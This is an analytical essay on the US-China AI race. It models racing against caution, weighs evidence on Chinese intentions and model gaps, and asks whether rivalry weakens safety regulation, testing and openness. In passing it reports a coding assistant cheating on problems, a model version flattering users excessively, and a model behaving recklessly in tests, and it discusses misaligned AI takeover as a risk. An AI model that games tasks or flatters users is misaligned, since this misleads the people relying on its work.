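
| Change to the example | Racing | Caution | Caution is better if *L* exceeds |
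|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 − 0.2*L* | 0.54 − 0.1*L* | 1 |
| Racing gives a 90% chance of being first | 0.72 − 0.2*L* | 0.54 − 0.1*L* | 1.8 |
| Caution gives a 70% chance of being first | 0.64 − 0.2*L* | 0.63 − 0.1*L* | 0.1 |
| Caution gives a 40% chance of being first | 0.64 − 0.2*L* | 0.36 − 0.1*L* | 2.8 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.56 − 0.3*L* | 0.54 − 0.1*L* | 0.1 |
| Racing carries a 15% risk | 0.68 − 0.15*L* | 0.54 − 0.1*L* | 2.8 |
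| Caution carries a 5% risk | 0.64 − 0.2*L* | 0.57 − 0.05*L* | 0.47 |
| Caution carries a 15% risk | 0.64 − 0.2*L* | 0.51 − 0.15*L* | 2.6 |

In every row, the threshold is the chance of controlled success that caution gives up, divided by the risk that caution removes. Nobody can estimate either to within five or ten percentage points, and errors of that size can move the threshold a long way. However, someone who thinks the drop from a rival's victory to loss of control is ten times the drop from their own victory to the rival's should choose caution in all eight rows.

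Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed the view that losing to communism would be worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that officials in an AI race might reason the same way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the example, an official who thinks losing the race is as bad as losing control sets *L* at 0, so racing scores 0.64 and caution 0.54. But even this official should prefer caution if it leaves at least a 72 per cent chance of being first, because a government that loses control of its superintelligence has not won either. A person can also choose to die rather than live under communism, but loss of control would kill people in countries that had no part in the race.

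### If the rival is more reckless

The example assumes that the risk is the same whoever gets there first. Amodei thinks Chinese projects would run greater alignment risks than American ones. Suppose the 20 and 10 per cent risks apply only when one's own side is first, and that a rival who is first has a 50 per cent chance of losing control whatever anyone else does. The total risk is then 26 per cent with either racing (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50) or caution (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50). Caution no longer makes the world safer, so racing is better however terrible loss of control would be, because it gives one's own side a higher chance of being first.

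If the rival's risk is 30 per cent, the total risk is 22 per cent with racing and 18 per cent with caution, and caution is better when *L* exceeds 2.5. So racing is safer only if the rival is much more reckless and doesn't hurry in response, which would raise its risk. There is little public evidence on whether Chinese developers are much more reckless. A Chinese official who swapped the 1 and the 0 would find the same reasons to race.

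In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei objects to treating AI development as a gamble with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. This is a fair criticism of any example with only two options. A policy that gave a 75 per cent chance of being first and a 10 per cent risk would be worth 0.675 − 0.1*L*. That is better than caution, and also better than racing unless loss of control is preferable to a rival's victory. Amodei tries to find such a policy by combining chip controls with slower development.

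Some safety measures may barely slow the country that adopts them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If that is right, a government could accept those demands without believing that loss of control would be much worse than a rival's victory. A long pause by one country alone would set it back much more.

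### How much being first is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that somebody could build AGI soon, but doubt that being first would bring complete domination. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level the leader can defeat everyone at the level below. Perhaps more realistically, a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would then need a large lead. Diminishing returns to compute and data make that hard to get, because advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it.

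Even a country with a large lead in models might take years to turn it into weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that AI will quickly bring military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

Aschenbrenner answers the point about factories by saying he expects AI to solve robotics, after which robots could build more robot factories and the leader in AI could make billions of drones. He also thinks hacking alone might shut down the armed forces of a country without superintelligence. Amodei is less certain about some of this, particularly nuclear deterrence, but says the stakes are too high to rely on the optimistic view.

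Neither answer shows that the advantage would be decisive. The Gulf War shows what an army can do with weapons 20 or 30 years ahead of its opponent's, but not how quickly a superintelligence could design, build and deploy weapons 20 years ahead of today's. Amodei's appeal to the stakes is a reasonable argument for preparing for a Chinese lead, but a weaker one for accepting a greater risk of losing control of superintelligence, since the stakes there are at least as high.

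Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first model the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring domination. With these payoffs, a side gets 3 whether it races or holds back if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it still does better by racing, which gives 1 rather than 0.

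Their conclusion depends mostly on the second change. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but if racing alone were worth even slightly more than 3, the prisoner's dilemma would return. Their arguments give good reasons to lower the 4, but don't show that it should fall all the way to 3. On the other hand, they set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. If they had included it, the payoff when both race might have fallen below 0, and letting the rival win would then be better than racing against it.

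### Theft and imitation

A rival could also catch up by stealing a finished model, which would spare it the cost of training one. Security specialists grade AI companies on a five-level scale, and only a company at the top level can withstand the most determined operations by a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that most assessments put the companies at level 2 or 3, and they thought no quick fix could get them to level 4 or 5 within months.

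Imitation works more slowly but is harder to prevent. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that a leader who speeds up often makes its competitors speed up too, because knowledge leaks. In 2017, Google published the design of the transformer, which today's language models are based on, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google.

Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a danger but concludes the opposite, that laboratories should tighten security at once. He thinks a thief less cautious than the original developer could even reach superintelligence first. Security advocates can add that a country with a tenth of the compute could run far fewer copies of a stolen model and would struggle to use it to develop the next one as quickly.

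If leads are brief, there is less reason to fear China as well as less reason to hope for an American victory. A Chinese lead would also be brief unless Chinese laboratories could protect their secrets much better or turn a short lead into lasting power. This objection most weakens the case for seeking a lead to gain time to proceed carefully, because the theft of a model can erase a two-year lead overnight. Tighter security would help protect that time but would require more secrecy.

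### Whether a leader would spend its lead

A lead only makes the world safer if the leader slows down when it needs to. OpenAI was the leading AI company in 2023 when it promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence, which included Aschenbrenner. The company disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, did not keep the promise. One company's conduct does not show what a government would do, but it is a reason to be wary of promises to use a lead for safety later.

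Anthropic is now a partial counterexample. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that in November the company promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. However, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and six weeks is very little compared with the year or two he hopes to gain. The delay also applies only to Anthropic, so a rival American company could use those weeks to overtake it.

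Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing makes it harder for developers to stop. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and those tests are of little use if the developer will go ahead whatever the results. Racing also leaves researchers less time to learn from each model. If it doubles the pace of development, they have half as long before the next generation replaces it.

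Advocates of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to study and to help with the research, so slower development would also slow alignment work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work, but many of the necessary steps are political, and laws and agreements between governments take time however good the models are. The reply also justifies racing only as far as models that are useful for research and then staying there for a while, which a racing government would find harder than getting there.

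A large lead might also make the other side more dangerous. Bauschard warns that a lead Americans regard as a safety margin could give China a reason to act before the advantage became permanent.

### What the winner does at home

In the example, a government's own controlled success had a value of 1, as if no danger remained after it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, and alignment by itself prevents only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. A small group could still use an obedient AI to seize power. A frightened rival could start a preventive war. Rapid changes could weaken society until it broke down, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lost control. An alignment method that worked on the first AGI might also fail on a later, more powerful system.

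Democracies also face the danger of a seizure of power. An American president with a perfectly obedient robot army would no longer depend on soldiers' willingness to follow orders, and Aschenbrenner admits that anyone with such power would be tempted to use it. He trusts the American founders' constitutional tradition to prevent this. Amodei, who is more worried, ranks democracies with strong AI just below the Chinese Communist Party as a possible threat, and lists AI companies like his own further down. He notes that some democratic safeguards are already eroding.

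He would still arm democracies with AI, but he wants to bar them from using it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens, and to make sure that no handful of people can operate a drone army without the cooperation of others. These limits are sensible, but somebody has to enforce them against a government that believes it is in a race for survival and so has a strong excuse for secrecy and concentrated authority.

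If, in the example, one's own controlled success had a 20 per cent chance of ending in a tyranny as bad as the rival's, it would be worth 0.8 rather than 1, and caution would be better when *L* exceeded 0.8. With a 50 per cent chance, the threshold would be 0.5. The danger of tyranny at home therefore strengthens the case for caution, but it would make the winner irrelevant only if tyranny were certain whoever won.

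## Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

Amodei and Aschenbrenner want the United States to stay ahead because they expect China to build superintelligence if it can. If China is not trying to, an American slowdown would be much less dangerous than they fear, and the United States itself would be causing much of the current rush.

In the strict sense, two countries are racing to superintelligence only if both are trying to build it, each knows that the other is trying, and each goes faster because of the other. If each would go at the same pace without the other, they are not racing, even if one is ahead. They are also not racing if one speeds up because it wrongly believes the other is trying to build superintelligence, although it will put in just as much effort as it would in a race. Countries can compete hard over AI sales, chips or weapons without racing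 to superintelligence.

### What the American government wants

American AI companies say openly that they want to build AGI and then superintelligence. The government's aims are less clear. The most explicit official call for a race came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, the commission proposed a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. But the commission only advises Congress and cannot start such a programme itself.

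Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from spring 2026, describes two ideas of winning. Several of President Biden's officials thought AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a lasting advantage, so they tried to stop China from reaching it. Some of Trump's advisers rejected this. Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events had more or less disproved. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning in terms of market share, saying it meant the world would run on American technology rather than Chinese.

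Trump's statements in September 2026 leave it unclear which kind of winning he means. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the United States is "leading China, and all others" and will continue to. Bessent said that month that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, which sounds closer to the Biden officials' view. But in the spring he had described the real threat to AI safety as "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", which is a worry about rules and markets. Both men want to beat China, but neither has said that the goal is superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond human ability.

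### What China wants

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted a general-purpose technology that would improve factories, hospitals, schools and government services, and were not aiming for AGI. His written testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), describes Chinese developers as running several other races: to make models cheaper to run, to get more people to use them, and to put AI into robots, cars and other machines.

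China's official plans support his view. Its main national AI strategy, AI Plus, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The strategy's targets are for adoption. Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition* lists them as over 70 per cent for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is a weak commitment. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's scarce AI chips, which a serious state project to build AGI would need to do.

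Efficiency is a weaker part of Chan's evidence against a race, because a company that is short of chips has to be efficient whether it is racing or not. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion for each token, so each token takes less than 4 per cent of the arithmetic that the full model would need. That saving would help a developer racing to superintelligence just as much as one selling a cheap chatbot. The emphasis on adoption and robots is better evidence, because chips and engineers used for customer service and factories are not available for training a larger model.

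Chinese companies' budgets also look too small for a race that depends on compute. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Export controls explain some of the difference, since Alibaba cannot freely buy the best chips, but Chan also points to Chinese companies' more limited access to capital.

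Many prominent Chinese scientists doubt that more compute is the way to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), think that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. If they are right, building robots is a step towards AGI rather than an alternative to it.

Some Chinese companies do want superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a keynote in Hangzhou titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". According to aisnackbytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)*, he called AGI a near-certainty and only a starting point, and expected AI to then surpass human intelligence and improve itself. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reported that the speech drove Alibaba's shares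 to historic levels. Wu may believe what he said, but he also had a good commercial reason to say it.

More companies were talking this way by late 2026. In November, jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs had the impression that these companies now believe in AGI but have not fully grasped the idea of superintelligence. If so, they could start an intelligence explosion while thinking of it as ordinary product development, which would be dangerous even if nobody were racing.

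Chinese leaders have long wanted to lead in AI. In 2017 the government set the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi telling officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. Leaders could have these aims while holding almost any view of superintelligence, or without having considered it.

### Where the story of a race came from

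Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge has done more than any other researcher to challenge the idea of a two-sided race. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three co-authors followed it in April 2026 with "When the Chips Are Down", which traces how technology companies have used the story. One of the co-authors based the Transformer article largely on that paper.

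They compare what people said about China with what those people were asking for, using public records such as newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and submissions to government. In 2017, for instance, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, from building data centres to loosening copyright rules.

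The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI did the same, urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Both won contracts during this period, up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* found that industry had mostly used the idea of an arms race to resist regulation since the mid-2010s.

This record shows that many people had a reason to exaggerate, but they may still have been right about China. Companies have also used the story of a race with China to argue for opposite policies, which makes it poor evidence of Chinese intentions. Anthropic says America must win and so should restrict chip sales, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

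Much of the sceptical literature also comes from or relies on the same few people. Transformer's editor is another co-author of "When the Chips Are Down", and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research groups that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip controls. The shared funder would give Transformer a reason to go easy on those groups, but the article doesn't, which makes it somewhat more credible. Chan's testimony and the Chinese plans themselves are stronger evidence that China is not racing.

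In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that American companies are racing one another and using the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) instead sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The claim that the superpowers are racing is easier to defend if the prize is technological and military power in general than if it is superintelligence.

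### Whether each country speeds up because of the other

Chinese experts know that Washington thinks it is in a race. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, says that the last three American administrations all treated China as their most important competitor in AI. Some Chinese commentators use similarly competitive language. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). But Gao is not an official, and preventing other countries from dominating AI is a different goal from being first.

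Chinese officials often express a different kind of fear. When Americans warned about extinction in September 2026, China dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing worries less about AI escaping control than about people using it to tear society apart. That worry gives a government reason to control AI tightly at home, but less reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

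Chips are the clearest case of one country speeding up because of the other. Chan says that China has a "Manhattan Project-like program", but its purpose is to make semiconductors without foreign help. China had planned since 2014 to lead the industry by 2030, and two rounds of American restrictions then made self-sufficiency an urgent national priority. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 per cent of their home market for AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. Both governments know what they are competing for in chips and respond to each other's moves, so this part of the rivalry is a race in the strict sense.

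AI models are harder to judge. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article in Lawfare, describes how knowledge leaks from leaders to followers, using OpenAI's o1 as an example. Released in September 2024, o1 was the company's first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. DeepSeek moved faster because of an American company, but a follower can benefit from a leader's progress without necessarily trying to overtake it.

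On the public evidence, American companies are racing one another to superintelligence, the two governments are racing in chips, and the American government is trying to beat China at AI in a broader, vaguer sense. The evidence does not show that the Chinese government wants superintelligence and is hurrying to get it first. This is enough to support the third premise of the distraction argument, which is only that policy centres on winning, but not the common reply that America must build superintelligence because China is about to.

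### How far behind China's best models are

People usually measure the gap between the two countries' models in months. They take the best Chinese model's score on a test and look up when an American model first reached it. If a Chinese model scores 70 per cent in September and an American one first did so in April, the gap on that test is five months. The estimates and comparisons made in 2026 vary quite a lot:

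- In April, Chan put China's top models "several months or more" behind, with American models clearly ahead overall in mathematics, reasoning, programming and long tasks.
- Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* put DeepSeek's V4 three to six months behind the latest ChatGPT that same month, but gave no method.
- Kimi K3, released in July, came fourth out of 189 models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, takes this as a sign that the gap is still shrinking.
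- In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

Most of this evidence fits a gap of roughly three to six months, but the gap depends heavily on the test. Zhou reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat both GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos 5 on one test of finding software vulnerabilities. Comparisons of released models can also make China look closer than it is, because American companies don't release some of their strongest models. And a gap in months is a poor measure of how much more the leading model can do. If models start to improve twice as fast, a country that stays five months behind will be twice as far behind in ability.

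China has kept up with far less hardware. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

Copying explains some of this success. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own on the answers, a practice known as distillation. DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly called itself ChatGPT. Chan takes these campaigns seriously but does not think they fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese researchers have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. The state-run China Daily published *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) under a headline accusing Washington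 of distilling Chinese models while blaming China.

A company that depends on copying a competitor can stay close to it while spending much less, but cannot get far ahead. Copying therefore makes a Chinese victory less likely and a large American lead harder to keep. It may also make Chinese models look more capable than they are, because a model trained on another model's answers can do well on familiar kinds of test questions and worse on unfamiliar work.

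Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Americans can build on them. DeepSeek built some versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. oiip's *The Great AI Game* describes open models consistently coming close to the best closed ones within months. A government that expected its companies' models to bring a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let them give the models to its rival. Open release makes much more sense for a country that is behind and wants customers.

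### The House chairmen's report

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, think those customers are themselves the danger. Their committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a report on 20 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the report's title as "Beijing's AI Playbook". Over seven months, the committees' investigators had questioned three American companies, received classified briefings and consulted AI developers and security firms.

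They found that Chinese open-weight models were already common in American business, mainly because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Airbnb, for example, runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer for a model. Bot Mutiny found no accusation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed.

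The chairmen compare this to Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that Beijing is using state money and low prices to make other countries dependent on its models, and that the terms are already getting worse. Some new licences require big companies to negotiate separate terms with the developer, and Beijing has reportedly considered withholding its most advanced models from foreigners.

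This is real competition, close to the contest over adoption that Chan describes and to Sacks's idea of winning, but it is not a race to superintelligence. The chairmen write that America is "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'", but they describe China as closing the gap with stolen knowledge. If Beijing did stop its companies from publishing their best models, that would be a reason to reconsider this conclusion, because a state that had come to see AI as a decisive weapon would probably do the same.

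They also write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas critical to national security, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example is the Zhipu model that matched Mythos Preview after five months, which is hardly different from six. It is more worrying that Zhipu published the weights, because the chairmen say anyone can strip out the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The risk of a cyberattack may therefore depend less on how far China is behind America than on how soon anyone can download a model with capabilities that America considered too dangerous to release.

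### Capability and intent

Security analysts have a good reason to distrust all this evidence about Chinese aims. A government can change its mind in a week, but building factories and training engineers takes years, so a careful rival prepares for what China could do rather than what it says it wants. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, adds that China knows it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. On that view, Beijing would speak calmly about cooperation even if it were determined to race.

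Calm words are weaker evidence of Beijing's goals in speeches for foreigners than in AI Plus. Beijing uses that plan to direct ministries, local governments and companies, so putting a false goal in it would mislead its own officials. But Beijing's intentions could still change, and Chinese companies already have models close to the frontier. DeepSeek needed only four months to follow o1 once it knew the approach worked. China also added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, so it would probably have less trouble than the United States in powering new data centres.

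However, China does not have enough chips, which are part of capability. To race to superintelligence, the government would probably have to take scarce chips from the companies and services that AI Plus is meant to help, which would be expensive and hard to hide completely. The argument from capability therefore supports watching closely for a concentration of chips, new secrecy or an end to open releases, but not acting as if all this had already happened.

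Acting as if the two countries are racing could help to bring a race about. Arbel and Tokson warn that each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which then invests more. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" already at work between American technology controls and China's responses. The effect can also extend to Chinese debates about safety. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

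Advocates of racing usually answer that China would race whatever America did. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that people tend to assume this rather than argue for it. The history of China's chip programme suggests that the assumption is only partly right. China wanted its own semiconductor industry long before the export controls, so American restraint would not have removed that ambition. But American pressure made the programme much larger and more urgent. If Chinese leaders respond the same way to pressure over superintelligence, treating China as a racer could turn the ambitions of a few companies into a national project.

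## Whether competition with China weakens safety policy

Even if American policy centres on beating China, critics who call the rivalry a distraction still have to show that this focus makes people less safe. It could lead officials to refuse to regulate AI companies, lead companies to test their models less, or create secrecy that keeps researchers from sharing what they learn. Competition between American companies and a general dislike of regulation could have the same effects, so critics also have to show that rivalry with China is the cause.

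### Refusing to regulate

The clearest example of a president holding back a safety measure because of China comes from May 2026. Officials feared that models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could help attackers break into important computer systems. The White House therefore drafted an executive order asking companies to share new models with the government voluntarily before release, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). On 21 May, hours before the ceremony, Trump postponed the signing. He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

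China may not have been the only reason for the postponement. Some sources told the trade publication Nextgov that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, mentions reports that David Sacks had raised concerns. Twelve days after the postponement, Trump signed a scaled-back version, which asks companies for up to 30 days of access to models before release. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, points out that the order expressly disclaims any power to license AI models or approve them in advance. So worry about China helped delay a voluntary scheme by less than two weeks, and may have weakened it.

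The AI Action Plan of July 2025 did more to set the direction of policy. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes its aim as keeping American supremacy in the race with China. The plan presents Trump's repeal of President Biden's main executive order on AI as an achievement, tells agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI development, and proposes to steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations. But the red-tape section of the United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) does not mention China. It gives "global leadership" as the reason for removing rules. It also says that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", which a government could say about any promising industry, with or without a rival.

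In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, Trump cited China directly. He suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Speaker Johnson wanted to bring industry leaders together but saw no need for panic. Sacks argued instead that Amodei and the other executives set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. His argument against government involvement does not depend on competition with China.

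Congress did not act either. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the September recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident. China was part of Johnson's reasoning, but Superville and Tang point out that even narrow attempts to regulate AI have failed over the years. They attribute this to Congress's general reluctance to regulate technology companies.

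At least one serious loss of safety staff was not caused by competition with China. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump had created to shrink the federal government, targeted every probationary employee for dismissal. Rendall and colleagues note that this meant dismissing most federal employees who worked on AI, including those working on AI safety. An administration that badly wanted to beat China at AI would have had good reason to keep them.

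Rendall and colleagues and Xin Qiang, the Fudan scholar whom Chen quotes on Washington's attention, rely on incentives and on what politicians say. None of them counts the hearings, bills or budgets devoted to China and to AI safety. The cases since 2025 show that American officials regularly cite China as a reason not to regulate, but are much weaker evidence that the same officials would otherwise have regulated.

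### Testing less

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that AI companies already cut corners on safety. He makes the case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. His main evidence is how little time companies allow for outside testing. Companies usually release a model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. By 2025, these cards typically described outside tests lasting a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

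Brundage accepts that testers had become faster and that this explains some of the change, but argues that if this were the whole explanation, companies would be fixing more of the known or easily discovered faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code reported that it cheated on problems.

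This inference is reasonable but not strong. A fault can survive until release because the company was in a hurry, because nobody knew how to fix it, or because the testers missed it. The test incidents of 2026 suggest that the last two matter a lot. Anthropic's tests had not revealed how recklessly Mythos 5 would behave, and another month of the same tests might not have either. Separating these explanations would require knowing which faults a company had found before release and how long it thought each would take to fix.

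Brundage also points out that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included a clause saying the company might relax its safeguards if other developers relaxed theirs. This is better evidence that competition affects safety, because it comes from the companies themselves. The clause has a sensible purpose, since a careful company that loses all its customers to a careless one has not made anyone safer. But if every company has the same clause, one company's lapse can allow all the others to relax their safeguards too.

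In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. This is an important case of a company weakening a promise that would have hurt its business to keep. It is weaker evidence about China in particular, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to every competitor, and Anthropic's closest competitors are also in California. The company has since promised to wait 14 days before a new model helps to improve the next one. That is also a commitment to slow down alone, but a much smaller one than a promise to stop.

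Brundage blames the corner-cutting he has observed on "fierce competition between companies". He expects competition between countries to make it worse later, as armed forces come to depend on AI and waiting seems intolerable. His evidence supports the claim that competition weakens safety, but most of it comes from competition among US companies.

China may still contribute indirectly. Competing companies often can't afford to be careful alone but could all be careful if the law required it of everyone, which is a standard reason for governments to regulate safety. If officials refuse to pass such a law because of China, the companies go on cutting corners against one another, and none of them needs to have thought about China at all. Sacks's suggestion that the companies just agree among themselves does not solve this, because each would have to trust the others to keep to the agreement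 while billions of dollars depended on breaking it. (Formal models of corner-cutting, which the next section describes, make this problem more precise.)

### Keeping secrets

Rendall and colleagues fear that racing will increase secrecy, but they also say that secrecy and technology controls around AI have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, and in 2026 American companies published detailed accounts of their own models' attacks on real systems, a kind of disclosure that would have been very unusual for a nuclear laboratory in 1950.

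Companies and officials that have kept safety information secret have not usually given China as the reason. Anthropic said it cut evidence from METR's October assessment because the evidence could help competitors, which include OpenAI as well as Chinese laboratories. The White House finalised its framework for voluntary testing in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The National Security Agency will run the tests under the June order, and its benchmarks are classified. Because the questions are secret, developers cannot train a model to pass them, but outside researchers also cannot tell whether they are any good.

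Sarah Kreps, a political scientist with a chapter in the same collection as Brundage's, thinks secrecy is more dangerous than speed. She worries most about a long period in which each government suspects that its rival is close to AGI but cannot tell how close, and so prepares for the worst. She would accept faster development if countries shared more information about it, for example by tracking compute and allowing audits of hardware. Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger, but he also wants rivals to share more information, through joint safety research, visits between laboratories and advance notice of major new models.

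Some secrecy is good for safety because it protects models from theft. Companies can keep a model's parameters secret and still publish how they tested it and what went wrong. Brundage thinks the United States and China might even prefer each other's AI laboratories to have good security, just as they prefer each other's nuclear weapons to be secure, because neither wants terrorists or smaller states to steal the most dangerous models.

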